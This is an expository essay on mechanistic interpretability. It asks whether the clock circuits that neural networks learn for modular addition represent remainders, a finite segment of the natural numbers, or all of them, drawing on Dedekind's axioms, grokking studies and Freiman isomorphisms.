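# Whether a neural network's clock circuit represents modular arithmetic or the natural numbers

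## The three candidate arithmetics and what it means to represent one

A clock circuit is a mechanism in some neural networks that places each number at an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. On a twelve-hour clock face, for example, 10 plus 3 gives 1. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute, first described clock circuits in small networks that had learned addition modulo a prime number. Large language models, which learn from ordinary text, represent numbers in a related form, on several circles at once. Researchers now understand a good deal about how these mechanisms work, but it is harder to say which numbers they represent.

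Suppose a circuit receives 5 and 7 and outputs 12. That is correct in ordinary addition. It is also correct in addition modulo 113, where the numbers return to 0 after 112, and in addition limited to the numbers 0 to 112, where any larger sum is undefined. The three differ on 100 + 50, which is 150 in ordinary addition, 37 modulo 113, and undefined in the third.

Testing the circuit on 100 + 50 doesn't immediately settle which arithmetic it represents. If the circuit has only 113 possible outputs, it cannot output 150 in any case. An eight-digit pocket calculator also fails on large enough sums, and most people would still say it does ordinary addition. So it helps to know exactly how the three arithmetics differ before looking at any circuit.

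### Dedekind's conditions

The natural numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Richard Dedekind stated the conditions that define them in an 1888 essay, which Wooster Beman translated into English for *Essays on the Theory of Numbers*. *Notes on Richard Dedekind's Was sind und was sollen die Zahlen?* (Joyce, 2005) goes through the essay paragraph by paragraph in modern notation. Dedekind starts at 1, but the Open Logic Project, a logic textbook, states the conditions starting from 0, which is more convenient here because remainders also start at 0.

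Take a set with a starting element, 0, and a successor operation that leads from each element to the next. Its elements are the natural numbers if four things hold:

- Closure: every element has a successor, and the successor is in the set.
- Start: 0 is not the successor of anything.
- Distinctness: different elements have different successors.
- Reachability: repeated steps from 0 lead to every element.

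Reachability is defined by "repeated steps", which seems to presuppose the counting that the definition is meant to explain. Dedekind avoided this circularity by requiring the set to be the smallest one that contains 0 and is closed under successor. The set then contains only 0 and the elements that successor steps from 0 produce.

Arithmetic modulo 113 has the elements 0 to 112, and the successor of 112 is 0. This return to 0 is called the wraparound. Closure, distinctness and reachability all hold, but start fails because 0 is a successor.

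An initial segment is the natural numbers from 0 up to some largest number, say 112 again. Here 0 is still not the successor of any element, no two elements share a successor, and repeatedly taking successors from 0 reaches every element. Closure fails because 112 has no successor.

Making 112 its own successor would give the segment closure, but 111 also leads to 112, so distinctness would fail. No other change can satisfy all three conditions, because in a finite set where every element has a successor and no two elements share one, every element is a successor, including 0. A finite structure must therefore violate closure, start or distinctness. The cycle violates start, and the segment violates closure. A network on a digital computer has only finitely many internal states, so it cannot hold a separate state for every natural number. That alone does not settle whether it can represent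 all of them.

With numbers starting from 0, Dedekind defines addition from the successor operation S by two clauses, m + 0 = m and m + S(n) = S(m + n). Adding 2 to 3 therefore means taking two successor steps from 3. On a cycle of five elements, 0 to 4, those steps lead from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 0, so 3 + 2 = 0, which is addition modulo 5. On the segment from 0 to 4, the first step reaches 4, which has no successor, so the second step can't be taken. All three arithmetics use the same definition of addition, and in this example they differ only in what, if anything, follows 4. This is a large part of why a circuit's handling of small sums is such weak evidence of which arithmetic it represents.

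### An image, a part, and a matching

Remainders are an image of the natural numbers. Dedekind proved that for any set with a chosen starting point and an operation that takes each element to an element of the set, exactly one map from the natural numbers begins at the starting point and applies the operation once each time the number goes up by one. For the cycle of 113 elements, this map takes each number to its remainder on division by 113. The map merges some numbers, such as 12, 125 and 238, which all go to 12. It also preserves addition, since the remainder of a sum is the sum of the remainders, modulo 113.

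The theorem needs the natural numbers as its source. Dedekind gives a small example, which Joyce repeats, of how it fails for a cycle. We can try to map a loop of two elements, a and b, into a loop of three so that each step around the first matches a step around the second. If a goes to the first element of the three, b must go to the second. The next step leads back to a, so a must go to the third, but it is already at the first. In general, a loop maps onto a smaller loop in this way only if the smaller length divides the larger. A number's last digit, which is a position on a loop of ten, therefore determines whether the number is odd or even, but its remainder modulo 113 does not, because 113 is not divisible by 2.

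An initial segment consists of the natural numbers up to some limit. It keeps different numbers distinct, and every sum defined in it has its ordinary value. Sums that exceed the limit are undefined, such as 100 + 50 when the segment stops at 112.

An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching between two structures that preserves their operations. Dedekind showed that any two systems that meet his conditions are isomorphic, so he could tell his readers to "entirely neglect the special character of the elements" and attend only to how the successor operation relates them. On this view, a pattern of activity in a network can stand for the number 12 as long as it occupies the right place among the other patterns. The cycle and the segment, however, are not isomorphic even when both have 113 elements with the same names, because 0 has a predecessor in the cycle and none in the segment.

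### Why order separates the candidates

Dedekind also defines "less than" through the successor operation, so that m is less than n if n is on the path that starts at m's successor. In the natural numbers, this makes exactly one of any two different numbers the smaller. On a cycle, the path from any number's successor leads back to that number, so every number would be less than itself.

The labels 0 to 112 can be put in order, but addition on the cycle doesn't preserve the usual order or any other. In the natural numbers, if m > a, then m + n > a + n. Suppose some ordering of the cycle had this property. Either 0 < 1 or 1 < 0. If 0 < 1, repeatedly adding 1 to both sides gives 1 < 2, 2 < 3, and so on up to 111 < 112 and finally 112 < 0. Together these imply 0 < 0, a contradiction. If 1 < 0, the same steps with the inequalities reversed give the same contradiction.

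A cycle's order is a relation among three elements. Starting from Monday, one reaches Wednesday before Friday, but Wednesday does not simply come later than Monday.

The initial segment keeps the ordinary order, and adding the same number to both sides of an inequality preserves it wherever the sums exist. Order therefore distinguishes the cycle from the other two candidates, but not the segment from the full natural numbers.

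Correct comparisons of single numbers would show little about how a network adds. It could add modulo 113 and separately store the fact that the label 3 comes before the label 8, much as people know that 3 o'clock comes before 8 o'clock in an afternoon. A better test is a comparison that involves a sum past the wraparound, such as whether the network treats its state for 100 + 50 as larger than its state for 100.

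### What there is inside a network to look at

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Between layers it holds a long list of numbers. That list, or part of it, is an internal state, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. An embedding is the internal state with which the network starts for a given input symbol. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that learned addition modulo 59, in which each number from 0 to 58 has its own embedding. The network uses the embeddings of two numbers to compute a score for each possible answer, and outputs the answer with the highest score. Training sets the embeddings along with the rest of the network. The set-up does not encode the fact that 6 comes after 5, so any arithmetic order in the embeddings comes from training.

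A probe is a simple classifier or regression that interpretability researchers train to read a property, such as whether a number is even, from a network's internal state. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Patching can test whether it does. The researcher copies part of the internal state from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. If the network is working on 5 + 8, and a piece of state from a run on 5 + 7 changes its answer from 13 to 12, then that piece carries something the network uses for the sum. A state's downstream use is what later layers do with it.

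The clock circuit puts a number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is the whole number of places round the circle from one number to the next. With p = 113 and k = 1, adjacent places are about 3.19 degrees apart. The number 5 is then at about 15.9 degrees and 7 at about 22.3, and the circuit combines them into an angle of about 38.2 degrees, the position of 12. As long as the total is less than a full turn, this looks like laying two lengths end to end along a curved ruler, which makes the segment reading tempting. The resemblance is weaker for larger k. When k is 17, the number 7 is already past a full turn, and adjacent places on the circle no longer hold consecutive numbers.

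The helix code represents a number by its position on several circles and one straight line. Each circle has a different period, which is the number of steps after which positions on it repeat. If the periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, then 37 and 137 have the same position on all four circles, because they differ by 100, a multiple of every period. Only their positions on the line, which increase with the number, are different. The circle positions look like remainders and the line position looks like ordinary size, so a single state seems to contain material for more than one of the candidate arithmetics.

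### Content, and why a match is not enough

The content of a state is what it represents, which determines what would make the state correct or incorrect. If a circuit outputs 37 for 100 + 50, the physical events are the same whichever arithmetic its states represent, but the status of the output differs. If the states represent remainders modulo 113, 37 is correct. If they represent natural numbers, 37 is a mistake. If they represent a segment, 100 + 50 has no answer in that arithmetic, and the 37 is noise.

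States that sit in a circle and add like remainders do not necessarily represent remainders, because isomorphisms are easy to construct. Any 113 pebbles match the cycle if we number them from 0 to 112 and define the "sum" of two pebbles as the pebble whose number is the sum of theirs modulo 113. With a different definition of the sum, the same pebbles match the segment. The pebbles represent neither, since nothing combines them. For a system to represent an arithmetic, it must at least carry out the matched operation itself.

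Even then, some ambiguity remains. Doubling every number modulo 113 sends 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 57 to 1, and it preserves every sum, so it is an isomorphism of the cycle with itself. Addition alone therefore doesn't determine which state on the circle is 1. That depends on which inputs produce the state and which outputs follow from it. The natural numbers don't have this ambiguity, because the only way to match them to themselves while preserving addition is to leave every number where it is.

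The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a related worry, that a state may correlate with something without being about it. Any model that predicts well will contain quantities that track the process behind its data, because tracking them is an efficient way to predict. A network that gets sums right will therefore contain something that correlates with the sum, whichever arithmetic we choose. Their main example is a pattern in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when the input concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. A pattern for bridges or for famous landmarks would also become active then. Templeton and colleagues therefore checked that the pattern reached its strongest activity only for this bridge. They then forced it to ten times its normal maximum, and the model described itself as the Golden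 Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take from recent philosophical work the requirements that a representation play a causal role in the relevant behaviour and that the system exploit it in a way that explains its success.

The check for specificity is hard to apply to numbers. A state for 12 should respond differently to 12 and 125 if it represents the natural number 12, but the same way to both if it represents a remainder modulo 113. A network whose inputs stop at 112 never receives 125.

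A representation must also be capable of error, and accounts differ on what this requires. On one view that Beckmann and Queloz describe, it is enough that outsiders can assess the output. Whether 37 is a wrong answer to 100 + 50 then depends on whether the assessor wants ordinary sums or remainders. Another view ties error to function: a state has the function of representing whatever its history of selection favoured, and training is a kind of selection. If the training examples included 100 + 50 = 37, the circuit's function is modular, while a mechanism of the same shape in a model that learned from ordinary text would have a different function. If a network's training sums never passed 112, its history fits all three arithmetics equally well, so this view can't determine which one the network represents.

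Psychologists have had a similar argument about children. Carey (2008), in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, holds that simple counting already represents "a finite subset of the natural numbers", and that much of the knowledge behind this is tacit, built into the counting procedure. This view is close to the segment reading of a circuit. Arithmetic structure can lie in the processes that operate on states as well as in the states.

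The disagreement is over how a child gets from there to all the numbers. One theory is that children learn what "one", "two" and "three" mean and then infer that each further word in the count stands for one more object than the word before. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, object that this inference is consistent with number systems that are clearly not the natural numbers. In their example, which Rips et al. (2008) return to, the twins Jan and Fran recite the same words up to "nine", learn the same small set sizes and draw the same inference. A count that started over after "nine" would agree with the ordinary one on everything either twin had encountered. The objection is related to Saul Kripke's argument that no finite record of a person's past additions determines which rule the person was following.

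*Bootstrapping in a language of thought* answers the objection with a computer model of learning. The model can arrive at the correct number system while still considering alternatives of the kind Rips and his colleagues propose, and it can learn those alternatives too. This shows that a learner can settle on one of the systems, but the result depends on the model's assumptions. To draw the same conclusion about a clock circuit, one would need to know the corresponding facts about the neural network, such as what its training favours and which sums it was trained on.

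This raises two questions about the circuits. The first is which arithmetic a circuit's states represent: remainders, a finite stretch of the natural numbers, or all the natural numbers. The second is whether each circle in the helix code represents something by itself. The circle of period 2 might represent whether a number is odd or even, and the circle of period 10 its last digit. Or the circles might represent the number only together. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, since a state could represent the integer 37 as a whole while one part of it represents that the number is odd.

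## Working out which operation a clock circuit computes

The clearest case of a clock circuit is in a small network that learned addition modulo 113. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out from its weights how it adds. The network is a transformer, the design that language models also use, with a single layer. Its input is a, b and an equals sign. Four attention heads copy information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, 512 neurons process it there, and the network scores each of the 113 possible answers.

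Like the networks of Zhong and colleagues, this one receives numbers as unordered symbols. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the training pairs but still failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Memorised answers could not produce that accuracy on unseen pairs, so the network must have learned some procedure.

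### How the network adds

The network first places each number on several circles, so the embedding of a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa) for several values of k, with w = 2πk/113 as before. Each k is the frequency of one circle, and Nanda and colleagues use the term "key frequencies" for those the network relies on. Here they are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, out of 56 possible frequencies, because k and 113 − k trace the same circle in opposite directions.

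The network then combines the two positions on each circle into the position of the sum, using the identities for adding angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These require products, whereas most parts of a transformer only add up weighted inputs. An attention head can compute products because it multiplies the information it copies by a weight, and both can depend on the inputs. Nanda and colleagues found two of the four heads doing this, each at a single frequency. The other two heads mainly strengthen the embeddings, and the neurons compute the remaining products.

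To choose an answer, the network compares the position of the sum with the position of each candidate c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This is 1 when the two positions are the same and smaller when they aren't. The network adds the values from all its circles and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. On the circle with k = 14, the number 60 is at 156.1 degrees and 70 is at 242.1 degrees. These angles add up to 398.2 degrees, a full turn plus 38.2 degrees, and 17 is at 38.2 degrees. On the other four circles, the sum of the two angles also lands on 17. With equal weights on the five circles (the trained network's weights differ somewhat), three of the candidates score as follows.

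| Frequency k | Answer 17 | Answer 18 | Answer 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 2.59 |

The table also shows why the network needs several circles. Every circle gives 17 its highest score, but on a single circle the lead can be tiny. With k = 14 alone, the answers 9 and 25 would score 0.998. The second circle puts those two almost opposite 17, so their total scores are clearly lower than 17's.

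When the right answer is 17, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 33, each sixteen away. The answer 18 is only one away, but it has one of the lowest scores of the 112 wrong answers. So a high score for a wrong answer doesn't mean that it is numerically close to the right one.

### The evidence for this account

Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and found that the embeddings, attention weights and neuron activations all vary periodically with the inputs. Only six frequencies were sizable in the embeddings, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five of them. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show what the network does with the waves.

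The weights from the neurons to the scores give further evidence of which operation the circuit computes. They consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine wave for each key frequency, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of the total size. Nanda and colleagues measured what the neurons feed into each pattern. For the cosine pattern with k = 14 it was mainly 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb), which is close to the equal coefficients that the identity for cos(w(a + b)) requires. For each of the ten patterns, a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) alone accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance across input pairs. Five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) accounted for 95% of the variance in the final scores, which number about 1.4 million over all pairs and candidates.

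Ablations are the strongest evidence because they test whether the network uses these quantities. An ablation removes or replaces part of a network's computation and measures how much worse the network performs. The measure here is the loss, which is lower when the network is more confident in correct answers. The loss was 0.00000024 before any ablation.

- Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply.
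- Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%.
- Reducing the neurons' activations to the terms in cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) lowered it by 77%.
- Blocking the ten patterns, so that the neurons could act on the scores only in other ways, raised it to 5.27. Guessing at random would give about 4.73.

Four more networks that started from different random weights used the same procedure with three or four key frequencies each. The frequencies varied between networks. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

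### Why 12 and 125 come out the same

The sums 5 + 7 and 60 + 65 reach the same point on every circle. With k = 14, the numbers 5 and 7 are at 223.0 and 312.2 degrees, which add to 535.2, or 175.2 after a full turn. The numbers 60 and 65 are at 156.1 and 19.1 degrees, which also add to 175.2. The sums match for every k because 125 exceeds 12 by 113, and adding 113 to a number rotates its angle by exactly k full turns. Adding more circles of this kind would therefore not distinguish the two sums.

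In the real network, the neurons also carry terms that depend on a and b in ways the formulas leave out, so their full activations for 5 + 7 and 60 + 65 may differ. But when Nanda and colleagues kept only the terms in a + b, the two sums had exactly the same activations, and the network performed better than before. The network therefore doesn't need the other terms to answer.

So the circuit's 113 sum states combine exactly as the remainders modulo 113 do, a structure called the cyclic group of 113 elements. The match covers the whole table, including sums above 112, and the ablations show that the network relies on the matched states. The pebbles in the previous section failed this condition because nothing combined them.

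### Which token is 1?

The match determines which token is 0, but not which number each of the other tokens stands for. Like the doubling in the previous section, multiplying every remainder by any nonzero remainder u preserves every sum, because ua + ub = u(a + b) modulo 113. There are 112 such relabellings, counting multiplication by 1. Božović and Kovijanić Vukićević (2015) study such relabellings as permutations of the remainders in *The cycle index of the automorphism group of $\mathbb{Z}_n$*. For a prime modulus, every relabelling leaves 0 in place, but for any two nonzero remainders, some relabelling takes the first to the second.

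The relabelling also changes the key frequencies. If we rename every token by doubling it, the weights stay the same and the network still adds correctly, but its key frequencies become 7, 39, 36, 21 and 26 instead of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we rename by multiplying by 14 instead, the circle with k = 14 becomes a clock face with consecutive numbers next to each other. The other four circles remain scrambled, and no labelling puts more than one of the five in order.

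Training doesn't favor any one labelling, because the random starting weights are drawn the same way for every token. As expected, different runs settled on different frequencies. In Dedekind's terms, the task defines addition but no successor operation, since repeatedly adding 14 goes through all 113 remainders, just as repeatedly adding 1 does.

The label 12 belongs to its token because the researchers wrote the data that way. This counts somewhat against reading the states as natural numbers, since addition on the natural numbers, unlike modular addition, singles out 1. It also limits the modular reading, because the task and the weights determine only a cycle with a marked 0, not the name "twelve". The meaning of the token "12" is more constrained in a language model, where it also occurs in dates, prices and counts.

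### The same clock for multiplication

Relabelling can turn one operation into another. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained the same kind of transformer with the same settings to multiply the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113. Zero is left out because any product with 0 is 0. Each of the other numbers is a power of 3 modulo 113, and the exponent is called its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers then amounts to adding their logarithms modulo 112. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 243, or 17 modulo 113.

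Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies, with none standing out. Nguyen sorted the numbers by their discrete logarithms before taking the Fourier transform, and four frequencies stood out: 2, 8, 47 and 56. In this order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their variation at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. The network appears to place each number at an angle proportional to its discrete logarithm and then add angles as before. Nguyen found similar patterns for ten primes between 59 and 113, and in about 80% of the runs with different random starts at 113.

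The evidence for multiplication is weaker than for addition because it consists of spectra and activation patterns, without ablations like those of Nanda and colleagues. The mathematics does not depend on this evidence, though. Relabeling the elements turns the multiplication table of the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113 into the addition table modulo 112. Someone with only the weights and no token labels could not tell whether the network was adding modulo 112 or multiplying modulo 113.

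The circle with k = 56 has only two positions, one for even logarithms and one for odd. The numbers with even logarithms are the squares modulo 113, so this component separates squares from non-squares. This can't happen in the addition network, where every circle has 113 distinct positions because 113 is prime.

### The pizza algorithm

A network can have the same circular embeddings as a clock circuit and still add differently. Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights they held constant. The second cannot use attention to multiply the inputs' embeddings together. It uses what they call the pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

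Return to 60 + 70 on the circle with k = 14. The midpoint between the positions at 156.1 and 242.1 degrees lies inside the circle, in the direction of 199.1 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 398.2, or 38.2 degrees, the position of 17. The doubling needs no multiplication of inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, and the network's neurons can easily compute absolute values. The price is that the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. Its distance from the centre here is 0.731, and in general it is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The score for a candidate c becomes

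|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

which is the clock's score multiplied by that distance. On a twelve-hour face, 1 and 7 are directly opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, so the algorithm can't separate the sums 8 and 10. Networks make up for this with several circles. With one circle left in its embeddings, the constant-attention network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and with three it answered 91.4%.

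Zhong and colleagues treated dependence on a − b as evidence of a pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that this dependence separates two kinds of network. They trained hundreds of networks modulo 59, with and without trainable attention, and also examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. With or without trainable attention, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the pizza's filled disc, and the activations were strongest when a and b were close together. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. Their networks differed in modulus, width and training data from the one that Nanda and colleagues analysed, so their results don't overturn the measurements at modulus 113, but they do cast doubt on the idea that the network finishes adding the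 angles before its neurons act.

The clock and pizza algorithms differ in one way that matters for which numbers the states represent. The sum state in a clock depends only on a + b modulo p, whereas the midpoint's direction and distance from the centre in a pizza together determine a and b, up to their order. The midpoint therefore contains enough information to tell whether the ordinary sum was 12 or 125.

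But the midpoint's distance from the center doesn't by itself reveal whether the ordinary sum reached 113. On a circle with p = 113 and k = 1, the distance is 0.9985 for 5 + 7, 0.9904 for 60 + 65 and 0.9996 for 62 + 63, so the distance for the sum below 113 falls between the distances for the two sums above it. The readout uses the distance only to weight each circle, so 12 still scores highest in all three cases. A pizza network could in principle keep track of ordinary sums, but the scoring formula gives no sign that it does.

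### The approximate Chinese Remainder account

By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, if a modulus is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, a number's remainders when divided by the factors determine its remainder when divided by the modulus. For instance, 91 is 7 × 13, so a number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 91. Either remainder alone would leave several candidates.

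A prime modulus has no such factors. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that networks do something similar anyway. If a neuron responds to a wave with frequency 11 and the modulus is 66, the wave has only six distinct positions, so the neuron responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder on division by 6. Such a set is a coset. With modulus 67, the wave never quite repeats, so the neuron responds strongly to numbers that are near each other on the wave's circle and less to those further away. They call such a set of neighbours an approximate coset. On their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and the network finds it where these overlap.

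For example, each of the five circles at 113 places 57 of the 113 candidates within a quarter turn of the sum 60 + 70, but only 17, the correct answer, is within a quarter turn on all five. The account also predicts that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues prove how many randomly chosen frequencies are sufficient. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that four have at least a 50% chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than a tenth of its own score. The five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained each had three to five frequencies.

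McCracken and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers. One wave in a plus one wave in b described most first-layer neurons well, whereas Nanda and colleagues had described them with products of waves. In networks without attention, replacing every neuron with a sum of such waves preserved perfect accuracy. When the modulus was 66, the networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

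*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a related description of two-layer networks, in which a majority vote across frequencies determines the answer. The clock, the pizza and the majority vote could all implement this general method.

In all of these accounts, the angles return to the start after 113 steps and 60 + 70 gives 17, so the network's answers match addition modulo 113. The accounts could differ on what each circle represents. If a single circle only narrows down the answer, its state may represent membership in a group of candidates, with the number itself appearing only once the circles are combined. For a composite modulus such as 66, some of those groups are true remainder classes, which makes it more plausible that one circle represents something by itself.

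The number of neurons taking part seems to matter less. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and changed only how the training procedure distributed its corrections among neurons. One version concentrated the computation in the equivalent of about 154 of 256 neurons, and the other spread it over about 254. Both used the same angle-based algorithm and answered nearly all the unseen pairs correctly. None of the three candidate arithmetics depends on how many neurons take part.

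### What a periodic picture does not prove

Plots of the embeddings can't distinguish clock networks from pizza networks, because both have the same circles. A formula can also fit well without being the one the network uses. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in their constant-attention network, the clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variance in the network's scores. That might have seemed good enough if they had not also tried the pizza formula, which accounted for about 99%.

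A wave in the embeddings may also play no part in the computation, like the sixth frequency in the network of Nanda and colleagues. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) proves that a spike in the frequency spectrum of a model's number embeddings doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the corresponding remainder from them. For image-generating networks that add, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) requires the researcher to find more than periodicity somewhere in the network. The researcher must also find the products of a term from a and a term from b that together represent a + b.

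The absence of a periodic picture also proves little. The multiplication network seemed to have no preferred frequencies until Nguyen reordered the numbers. And many networks that add correctly don't have circular embeddings in any order that Zhong and colleagues examined. Among their transformers with perfect accuracy, 34% of those with one layer met a strict test for circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. These networks produce the same addition table modulo 59, but Zhong and colleagues left open how.

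Interventions on the network are better evidence than pictures, but they don't always identify a single algorithm either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several algorithms could be causally aligned with the same network, meaning that changes to the algorithm's steps corresponded to changes in the network's internal states. For the network at 113, we can therefore be less sure whether the algorithm is clock, pizza or approximate cosets than we can be of the addition table. Nanda and colleagues checked the table on every pair kept out of training, and it stays the same whichever algorithm the network uses.

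## Finding the inputs on which modular and ordinary addition differ

The network's addition table mod 113 has 12,769 input pairs. Modular and ordinary addition differ on the 6,328 pairs whose ordinary sum is 113 or more, and on those the network gives the modular answer. The two additions agree on the other 6,441 pairs, so testing only those would show that the network is nearly perfect but not which addition it performs.

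Nanda and colleagues chose the modulus themselves, so they knew on which inputs modular and ordinary addition differ. When a network has learned a circuit from ordinary text, nobody knows in advance whether the circuit wraps around, or at what number.

### How large the modulus has to be

Suppose that the inputs are the numbers 0 to n − 1 and that we suspect a modulus N. We can't always compare the network's answers with the right ones, since it may have no symbol for a large sum. But we can ask whether two pairs of inputs have the same sum. The pairs 60 + 65 and 5 + 7, for example, have the same sum modulo 113 but not in ordinary addition. The two additions agree on a set of inputs if they agree on every question of this kind. For any inputs a, b, c and d, this means that

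a + b = c + d exactly when a + b and c + d leave the same remainder on division by N.

Two pairs of inputs with the same ordinary sum also have the same modular sum, so the two additions can differ only when two unequal ordinary sums are a multiple of N apart. Ordinary sums range from 0 to (n − 1) + (n − 1) = 2n − 2. If N is at least 2n − 1, no two sums are far enough apart, so the additions match on all inputs. If N is 2n − 2 or less, some pair of inputs adds up to exactly N, and modular addition, unlike ordinary addition, gives that pair the same sum as 0 + 0.

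For the inputs 0 to 99, the modulus has to be at least 199. Just below that, very few pairs reveal the wraparound.

| Modulus | Pairs, out of 10,000, whose sum reaches the modulus |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 |
| 113 | 3,741 |
| 150 | 1,225 |
| 190 | 45 |
| 198 | 1 |
| 199 | 0 |

With a modulus of 190, modular and ordinary addition differ on 45 pairs, and a test on 100 random pairs would miss all of them about 64% of the time. Testing only the largest inputs, 99 + 99, is enough to distinguish the two.

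A Freiman isomorphism, named after Gregory Freiman, is a matching that preserves every equality between sums of two elements. It demands less than an ordinary isomorphism, because the sums don't have to belong to the set. The remainders 0 to 99 modulo 199 match the integers 0 to 99 in this way, but the full cycle of 199 remainders doesn't match any set of integers. Green and Ruzsa (2004), in *Sets with Small Sumset and Rectification*, quote Freiman's description of integers adding on "the line" and remainders on "the circle", which is "broken up" for sets of remainders that are not too large. The condition also appears as the "no wrap-around principle" in *Freiman homomorphisms*, part of Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics.

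Freiman's remark covers only one addition. For sums of k numbers, Green and Ruzsa's condition becomes k(n − 1) < N. With inputs 0 to 99 and a modulus of 199, sums of two numbers behave as they do in the integers, but 99 + 99 + 99 is 297, which has the same remainder as 98. For sums of three numbers to behave as they do in the integers, the modulus would have to be at least 298.

Testing only a few tokens is also risky, even when their sums wrap around. Green and Ruzsa note that if N is prime, any set of fewer than log N / log k remainders modulo N adds like some set of integers in sums of k numbers. For sums of two numbers modulo 113, that covers every set of six or fewer. For example, the tokens 0, 56 and 57 add exactly like the integers 0, −1 and 1, even though 56 + 57 wraps around to 0. If the token labels are only a convention, as they are in the small networks, testing these three tokens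 can't rule out addition on a line.

### Training data that never wrap around

A network's training data can leave the modulus open in the same way. *Convergent Evolution* describes transformers with about 300 million parameters, trained from random weights only on addition problems. There were two runs with each of two training procedures, Muon and AdamW, and each run had a different random start. Every run used 3 billion tokens, and only the tokens after the equals sign counted towards the loss. The tokenizer, which cuts text into the symbols that a model reads, gave each number from 0 to 999 its own token and split longer numbers into groups of three digits.

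In the 3-digit task, the problems were all the pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 whose sum was at most 999. There are 500,500 of them, so the networks saw each one roughly a thousand times. Since no sum reaches 1000, the problems are the same whether one reads them modulo 1000, modulo 1111 or as ordinary addition. (If the researchers had included every pair, the modulus would have had to be at least 1999.)

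The networks learned different representations of numbers. Those trained with Muon developed periodic patterns, but without the usual periods of 2, 5 and 10. One AdamW run grokked the task after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens. The other never solved all its training problems, and its accuracy on unseen problems stayed at chance.

In the 9-digit task, the numbers had one to nine digits, and many took up several tokens. In every run, accuracy now rose smoothly to near-perfect, and the model learned the same periodic code, from which probes could decode remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10.

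The explanation lies in what each output token has to be. Number the three-digit groups of a and b from the right, starting at 0. Each group of the answer is then

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) modulo 1000,

where the carry γᵢ is 0 or 1, and γ₀ is always 0. To add 347,862,915 and 120,451,208, start with 915 + 208 = 1123, which gives 123 and a carry of 1. Then 862 + 451 + 1 = 1314 gives 314 and another carry, and 347 + 120 + 1 = 468. The answer is 468,314,123. At the level of tokens, these data contain plenty of wraparounds, although the task as a whole is ordinary addition.

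These networks also used the same embedding table to read tokens and to score possible answers, so training them to get remainders modulo 1000 right shaped the embeddings directly. This would explain the periods of 2, 5 and 10, which all divide 1000, and it fits with the periods changing when the researchers wrote the numbers in base 15.

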